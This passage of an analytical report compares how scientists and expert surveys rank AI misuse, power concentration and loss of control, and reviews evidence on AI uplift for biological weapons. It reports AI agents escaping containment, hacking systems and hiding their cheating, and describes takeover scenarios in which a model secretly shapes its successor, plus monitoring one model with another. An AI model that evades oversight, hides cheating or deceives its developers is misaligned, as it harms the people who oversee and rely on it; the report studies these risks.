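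They may also have changed what he needed to explain. In April, he was telling an audience already familiar with rogue AI that technical safety wouldn't be enough. By September, journalists were asking him about AI agents breaking into computers. He still ended the AFP interview by saying he hoped for a world closer to democratic values and "values of power sharing".

### The list in Bengio's Security Council speech

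*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, lists three global threats: first, misuse, for example by terrorists; second, concentrated power; and third, loss of control.

He never said that the order of his numbered list meant anything, though it matches his April view that power concentration was more likely than loss of control. If he meant it as a ranking, he put loss of control last even though he had opened the speech with it. His first paragraphs were about uncontrolled agents that had attacked computer systems and hidden their cheating, and he went straight from them to the "unprecedented threat" that the Council faced. Loss of control had also been the main theme of his AFP interview eight days earlier.

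A simpler explanation is that he ordered the threats from least to most powerful, which is a natural way to set out a classification. He did the same in the December 2025 essay, moving from weak actors to strong actors to AI that no actor controls. His audience may also have influenced the order, since every government on the Council opposes terrorists with bioweapons, but a warning about concentrated power applies to some of those governments.

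His proposals don't follow the numbering either. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy, and he wanted governments to license advanced AI as they do medicines and aircraft. Both measures could help against misuse and loss of control. On power, he objected that a small group in a handful of countries was making choices that affect everyone. He most likely wanted the Council to act on all three threats at once and numbered them only to tell them apart.

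### Barak expects many causes at once

Barak asked in July 2026 what would have gone wrong if, a decade or so later, the arrival of AGI had turned out very badly for the United States or for humanity. His essay, Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes five families of bad scenarios, which can overlap:

- *Catastrophic misuse*, in which people use AI for devastating cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
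- *Misalignment and loss of control*, in which AI disempowers people or causes them mass harm.
- *Concentration of power among a few people*, either because extreme inequality creates a permanent ruling class or because bad actors use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states.
- *A geopolitical shift towards authoritarianism*, in which AI lets authoritarian countries dominate democratic ones.
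- *A "hot mess"*, in which many smaller failures add up to disaster and no single event explains it.

Two of the five are about power, and Barak says he is particularly concerned about its concentration, though he doesn't claim that it is the most likely disaster. This concern makes him wary of remedies that would hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between AI companies, or let only a chosen few use the best systems. He thinks a future controlled by AI and one controlled by a small group of unelected people would both be bad, even if everyone were materially well off. A scientist who thinks this way has less reason to rank loss of control as far more severe than dictatorship, because ordinary people lose the power to govern themselves in both cases.

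He thinks a permanent economic underclass could not last while voters can still elect a government that helps them. He worries more that democracy itself could fail, because laws haven't caught up with AI and because legislatures and courts have been slower to adapt to it than the executive they are supposed to check. On geopolitics, he writes partly as an American who wants the United States and its democratic allies to stay ahead of China, a view that scientists elsewhere may not share.

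Barak compares two stories about loss of control from the safety community. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that suddenly becomes capable enough to escape and take over. In *AI 2027*, a company uses each generation of AI to build and align the next, until one of them secretly shapes its successor to suit its own goals. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. He can't rule it out, but he now considers it less likely than he once might have and expects people would see warning signs.

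His reason is that he thinks today's models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that when they fail at a task, the failure is usually still related to it. A model might follow its instructions literally but ignore their purpose, or break a common-sense rule because it puts too much weight on finishing. It doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working on an unrelated plan. If that is right, developers can use one model to monitor another without expecting the two to conspire.

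The incidents of that summer are mixed evidence for this. Agents that escape containment to cheat on an assigned task are still pursuing the task, if badly. But Bengio describes agents coordinating towards goals nobody had specified, which is closer to the behaviour Barak thought models did not generally show. Barak allows that even bounded misalignment could do great harm once people trust AI with high-stakes work. He also expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as AI takes over more of AI research. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but he doesn't regard this as settled.

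If things went badly, he would bet on the hot mess as the cause, which is the closest he comes to ranking the risks by likelihood. In his example, voters blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Companies then build fewer data centres and sell the remaining computing power to their richest customers. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and restricts new models to national security work and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme in response. Eventually one side believes it has a brief military advantage and strikes first.

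Misuse, inequality, government secrecy and great-power rivalry all contribute to this disaster, as do misaligned systems, which reveal what the secret models can do. None of these would have been catastrophic alone. Barak's answer combines several risks, so a survey that asked him to choose between misuse, power concentration and loss of control would not capture it. He is guessing which kind of disaster is most likely if one happens, and his guess leaves open how likely a disaster is.

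Barak is less alarmed than Hinton or Bengio. He calls himself an optimist and thinks it more likely than not that the years after 2030 will be very good for humanity. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, also thinks humanity will probably survive, so the difference is clearer in what they recommend. Hinton and Bengio both signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support for it. Barak thinks a verified pause is worth keeping as an option but doubts it would be a simple remedy, and he wants companies to keep releasing advanced models widely, with safeguards.

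Barak ranks power concentration above misalignment, but he doesn't rank misuse by individuals above it. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though he is less certain about biological weapons. He differs most from Hinton and Bengio in doubting that a bad outcome would fit a single category of risk.

### Yao, Sutskever and Russell

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who won the 2000 Turing Award, has become one of the most prominent Chinese scientists to warn about catastrophic AI risk. In May 2024, he joined Bengio, Hinton and others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* article that names large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. Yao, Bengio and Hinton stress different things when they speak for themselves, so the shared list is weak evidence of how any one of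 them would rank these risks.

Yao signed a more revealing statement in Beijing that March, again with Hinton and Bengio. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and proposed five red lines for AI. Three deal mainly with loss of control. They forbid AI to copy or improve itself without human approval, to seek undue power, or to deceive its developers and regulators about such abilities. Another forbids AI that would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The fifth forbids AI that carries out major cyberattacks on its own, which could be misuse or loss of control depending on who started them. None would stop a government from using obedient AI to control its citizens. That omission may reflect what Chinese and Western participants could agree on more than what Yao or anyone else believed.

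The same group's July 2025 statement from Shanghai, which Yao also signed, was mostly about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control. The documents Yao has endorsed are therefore consistent with ranking misuse alongside misalignment but not above it, and they give more space to control. Because they are joint texts, they are weaker evidence of his personal ranking than Bengio's answer to a direct question.

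Ilya Sutskever is a clearer case of a machine learning scientist who puts loss of control first. He studied under Hinton, helped create the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning famous, and co-founded OpenAI. In July 2023, he and Jan Leike, an established safety researcher, launched a team there to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. They warned that such AI could disempower humanity or even drive it extinct, and that nobody had a way to stop it from going rogue. They mentioned misuse, economic disruption and disinformation as problems for OpenAI's other teams. That October, Sutskever told *MIT Technology Review* that his new priority was preventing a rogue superintelligence. In 2024 he left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, a company with that stated purpose.

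The description "misuse alongside or above misalignment" doesn't fit him. His choice is mainly evidence of where he thought his skills would help, since an expert in training neural networks can do more about alignment than about dictatorship. He is also less new to these concerns than Hinton, because OpenAI's founders had talked about the dangers of advanced AI since 2015.

Stuart Russell, who belongs to the older safety community, was worried about both misuse and loss of control several years before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm. The control of intelligent machines has been his main subject for years, and in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), Gardels turned to him to explain how an OpenAI model had come to hack into another company's platform. But Russell has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, and in 2017 he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film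 about tiny drones that hunt down and kill people.

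## What surveys of AI researchers show

Hinton, Bengio and Barak may not be typical of scientists who worry about AI. Surveys have reached thousands of other people who build or study it. In surveys that compared deliberate misuse with AI that pursues its own goals, respondents usually put misuse ahead. But the lead is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in a 2025 study of risk specialists, and it rests partly on ambiguous answers in a 2024 survey of AI researchers. None of the surveys identifies the newly concerned scientists separately.

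### A near tie among risk specialists

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

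Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

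The table shows results for the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment. The first four columns of results cover a business-as-usual scenario, with no new safeguards. The last covers a scenario in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
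|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 3.44 or lower | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

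The main results table lists intervals only for the five most severe risks, which do not include misalignment. The 17% figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained under mitigation and the 8-point fall.

Weapons lead power centralisation by 3 points and misalignment by about 4. The intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so each gap needs its own margin of error. If the answers on weapons and power are treated as independent, the gap could plausibly range from a 6-point lead for power to a 12-point lead for weapons. Some experts rated both risks, which would narrow that range, though probably not enough to rule out a tie. If the interval for misalignment is about as wide as the one for dangerous capabilities, which a similar number of experts rated, the gap between weapons and misalignment could range from a 4-point lead for misalignment to a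 12-point lead for weapons. The severity scores are closer still, with weapons and power only 0.02 apart on a five-point scale.

These margins cover only the chance of having drawn a slightly different group of experts. They don't account for different people having rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subject, and weapons specialists and misalignment specialists may not exaggerate equally.

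How the risks rank also depends on the measure. False information scores at least as high as misalignment on average severity, yet experts thought it less likely to be catastrophic. A risk that is almost certain to do moderate harm can have a high average score, while experts disagree about whether misalignment could lead to the worst outcomes at all. Some panellists doubted that AI could have goals of its own, and others thought a disaster was unlikely but would happen very fast if it came. Because opinions were so divided, a mean of 17% may be close to the views of very few panellists.

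Experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for weapons, from 18% to 11% for power centralisation, and from 17% to 9% for misalignment. The proportional reduction was smallest for power centralisation (39%) and largest for misalignment (47%). One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to gain from it. These differences don't support strong conclusions, because the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether a large fall meant that a risk was easier to reduce or only that it started higher.

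Saeri and colleagues report that five risks, including weapons and power centralisation, stayed above 10% even with mitigation. Misalignment fell about one percentage point short, and they chose 10% only as a convenient reference level, so the result does not clearly separate misalignment from those five.

They also asked experts, whatever their specialism, to pick up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, fewer than ten people ahead of power centralisation (23.5%). Disinformation and influence came next (22.1%), followed by dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

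Misalignment did not rank in the top five, perhaps partly because of how the list divided the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could do mass harm by deceiving people or copying itself, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or accident. An expert worried about rogue AI could have picked dangerous capabilities, misalignment or loss of human agency. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines an individual making a virus with a state's autonomous weapons programme, so its first place does not show that experts were more concerned about misuse by individuals than about abuse of power by governments.

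### How sorting the answers changes the order

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

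Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use drew 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% and jobs 7.1%. Alignment and control (4.0%), power concentration (3.9%) and existential risk (3.4%) ranked lower.

With so many answers, sampling error is only about one percentage point for the largest categories, so answers clearly mentioned malicious use more often than alignment, as the team defined those categories. The order of alignment, power concentration and existential risk could easily be due to chance.

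The definitions are a bigger source of doubt. "Misuse" here means incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include a doctor relying on a chatbot for a diagnosis. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave specific cases, so it was often unclear who they had in mind or whether harm was intended. The boundary of "malicious use" is also unclear. The team defined it as intentional harm by members of the public or criminals, but illustrated it with a respondent's complaint about armed forces and profit-hungry corporations.

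The next table regroups the published categories. Each step to the right adds related worries to those already counted.

| Risk | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use: 10.6% | Plus fraud and manipulation: 13.4% | Plus the vague "misuse" answers: 23.3% |
| Power concentration | Power concentration: 3.9% | Plus technology companies and the profit motive: 9.2% | Plus inequality: 13.0% |
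| Loss of control | Existential risk: 3.4% | Plus alignment and control: 7.4% | Plus advanced AI, general safety fears, lack of human oversight and disempowerment: 13.9% |

Misuse ranks first in every column, but power concentration and loss of control swap places in the last one. Without the vague answers, the widest totals are 13.4%, 13.0% and 13.9%, and misuse no longer leads. Comparing the widest version of loss of control with malicious use alone would also put loss of control first, while counting only existential risk would put it near the bottom.

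These totals are upper limits, because an answer in two categories counts twice. For the categories about use, the double counting seems modest. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while the four separate figures add up to 26.8%. The double counting may be larger for loss of control. Alignment and existential risk could together account for between 4.0% of answers, if every answer in the smaller category is also in the larger one, and 7.4%, if the two don't overlap. The team also reports that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable worry about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't think it is inevitable. If the 5% covers both categories, the true total is probably near the bottom of that range.

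O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a correction to the AI safety community's emphasis on speculative dangers. The figure shows that extinction is rarely AI researchers' main worry, but not that they think it improbable, because respondents could name only one worry and weren't asked how likely anything was. Karanam concedes that the figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

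### The 2023 survey by AI Impacts

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did ask about probabilities in an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they reached. The survey took place in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so its results are now best read as a record of opinion at that time.

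Of the survey's respondents, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for false information such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people (73%), and worse economic inequality (71%). The other six scenarios were biased AI making injustice worse, a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right", people spending less time with each other, automation leaving most people economically powerless, AI with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions, and automation making it hard to find meaning in life.

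The catastrophe from wrongly set goals was outside the top five, so at most 71% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30% did, as with every scenario. It came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by "extreme" answers alone. Dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers had tied at 73% when both levels of concern were counted, but fewer respondents were extremely concerned about dangerous groups, which dropped to fifth, behind authoritarian rulers.

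Two of the eleven scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals. Respondents rated each scenario separately, so concern about one didn't lower the rating of the other, and splitting the risk distorted the results less than it did in the London survey. Grace and colleagues caution that people may have called a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it was likely, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons.

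Answers in the same survey seem to depend on wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists three questions about extinction, each given to a different, randomly chosen group. One asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. A third version limited the first question to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so the median for that question should not be higher than for the first if both groups held the same beliefs. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

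Subtracting the estimate for loss of control from the total extinction risk would give a negative number, so it can't show how much of that risk these researchers attributed to misuse. Respondents may also give higher estimates for "loss of control" when a survey names it than when they have to think of it themselves, as in the London survey.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

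### Forecasts from May and June 2026

The most recent figures come from LEAP, a standing panel that makes regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked the panel about major risks. They also asked members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, the same questions.

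In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation by people was in a lower group with transport accidents. Accidents, which hardly feature in the argument between misuse and loss of control, may be among the more likely ways for AI to cause a disaster of this size.

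The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

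Under rapid progress, the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times higher, and the one for 2030 is about twelve times higher. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. These forecasts don't separate an engineered pandemic from an AI takeover, so they don't show which of the two experts considered the greater risk.

The median expert expected little change by 2040 in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, now two (China and Russia). If AI progress was rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that the number would reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. The 25% is well above the 5% chance of mass death by 2050 under rapid progress, but the event is much less extreme because two democracies could turn authoritarian and later recover. The forecast does not cover a permanent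 worldwide dictatorship of the kind Bengio fears.

The LEAP figures also make the Delphi percentages look high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a one-in-four chance that the first major harm event, if one happened by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI event, from any cause, that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The comparison is rough, because one study uses the mean and the other the median, and because the Delphi definition also includes damage to rights and democracy. Still, the Delphi panel was probably too pessimistic or counted too much as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events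 higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### Whose views the surveys measure

The surveys differ in whom they asked and how far ahead they looked.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | 15% | 30 years for the eleven scenarios |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% started | None given |
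| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of tracked invitations | 5 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Experts from a standing panel, superforecasters and the public | Standing panel | To 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2100 |

People probably rank misuse higher when asked about a short period. Someone who, like Hinton, expects misuse to do serious harm first could rank weapons above misalignment for the period up to 2030 and reverse the order for the century. Experts on the LEAP panel thought mass death from AI was 10 to 25 times more likely by 2100 than by 2030, depending on the speed of progress. But nobody asked the same people about the same list of risks over two different periods, so the effect on the ranking is a guess. All four surveys finished before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

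Low response rates can bias a survey if people who answer hold different views from people who don't. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by paying respondents $50 and describing the subject vaguely. They also compared some respondents with some non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. The London and Delphi teams both accept that their volunteers may not be representative, and the Delphi team suspects that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are more worried than most.

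A more basic problem is that newly concerned scientists barely appear in these surveys. The Delphi panel consists mostly of people who already worked on AI risk, and the two large surveys reached researchers of every opinion, few of whom had studied the question closely. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. None of the surveys reports when its respondents became concerned.

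AI Impacts' breakdown of the 2023 answers is the nearest thing to a sample of prominent scientists. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as the 58% for all respondents. However, researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, and the breakdown does not cover misuse or concentrated power.

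*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with other AI specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
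| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups were far apart on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI, but fairly close on whether it would try to preserve itself. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about whether people could stop such a system. Academics were less dismissive than their answer about overstated risks suggests, since on average they agreed that technical researchers should consider catastrophe.

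Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and their average ratings all fit a total divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Most came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The large gaps on switching AI off and on overstated risks probably reflect a real difference, but the small gap on self-preservation could be due to chance.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about ideas from safety research. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but people who doubt that AI is dangerous have little reason to read about how to align it, so their doubt could be why they know less.

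## The case for putting biological and cyber misuse first

Surveyed researchers tend to put misuse slightly ahead of misalignment. The argument for agreeing with them has five premises:

- Some people already want to cause mass harm.
- AI reduces the skill they need.
- It can do this without being AGI and without having goals of its own.
- One successful attack could kill a very large number of people.
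- Safeguards can't keep dangerous help from these people indefinitely, because users can remove them from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

Most arguments about loss of control depend on AI that is more capable than today's. The case for putting misuse first mainly needs AI to get better at what chatbots already do. Hacking supports the premise that attacks are likely, and biology supports the premise that they could be catastrophic. Criminals attack computers every day but rarely kill anyone, while an engineered virus could kill millions but biological attacks hardly ever happen.

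### How many people would try

In his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, Barak points out that individuals, organised criminals and states all carry out cyberattacks, whereas biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. These attacks could be rare because few people want to commit them, or because those who want to can't. AI makes them easier to carry out but doesn't change how many people want to commit them.

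There is some evidence of interest in biological misuse. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that Anthropic found concerning. Neither shows that anyone was planning an attack, since people also ask such questions out of curiosity or for legitimate research. The premise is secure for cybercrime, but for biology it depends on the idea that even a handful of capable people would be too many.

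### Test scores and laboratory results

AI models do better than most virologists on written tests of virology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems on which experts average 22%. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model that did well on a version of this test, cautions that the test does not directly measure success in the laboratory or how much a model improves its user's work.

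AI also helps novices a great deal when all the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

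The best evidence on laboratory work is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The others had only the internet.

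Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

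AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the range does make an average effect above 2.6 unlikely for the models of that summer. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

Earlier studies were much smaller. The table includes several that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares.

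| Study | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised attack-planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
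| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |

One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Participants in both halves of the big trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

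Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the trial's records that the models often gave bad advice, which offers another explanation for the result. One task began with a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing it. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Some of those without a workable plan might have failed even with one, and the 41% is for the AI group alone, so it does not measure uplift. Still, it suggests that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with current models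 could well find a larger effect.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separating routine skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the routine skills, and that American universities alone award over 130,000 biology degrees a year. The trial partly supports them, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But after eight weeks, about 94% of all participants had not finished the core tasks, even though they were given materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to obtain.

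The danger implied by a ratio such as 1.4 or 2.6 also depends on the baseline risk it multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups attempt a biological attack over a decade and each has one chance in 10,000 of killing 10 million people. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI made each group 2.6 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 2.6%, and expected deaths would rise from 100,000 to 260,000. If AI also led ten times as many groups to try, the chance would be about 23%. No laboratory trial can measure how many people would try, which is one reason the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked its forecasters about factors outside the trial.

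### What Anthropic concluded about its own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it in a way that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the very few specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

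In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold. It treated the model as if it had passed that threshold but concluded that it had not crossed the higher one. It judged that, with its safeguards, the catastrophic risk was "low, but still not negligible". In June, Anthropic had said that the judgement about the higher threshold was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

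Experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 found it useful but limited. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A group of Anthropic's science fellows attempted the same kind of work, and reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible. The model was overoptimistic and sometimes guessed at important figures. Users carried these errors forward unless they knew enough to catch them by challenging the model.

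These results make trained scientists a more immediate worry than complete beginners. In a harmless exercise on crop disease, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI, and the graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that experts may use AI to make up for what they don't know about a neighbouring field. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each has much less left to learn. Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about novices, so it could leave out the people AI helps most.

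Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that no team using it produced a report scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but complained that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes" and said Anthropic should specify what result would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair, especially since Anthropic sells the model it is judging.

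### Whether this needs AGI

An AI doesn't need to be AGI or have its own goals to help someone with a known weapon. Even a specialised program can be dangerous. MIT Technology Review mentions that a drug-discovery AI, used for the opposite of its intended purpose, could generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon.

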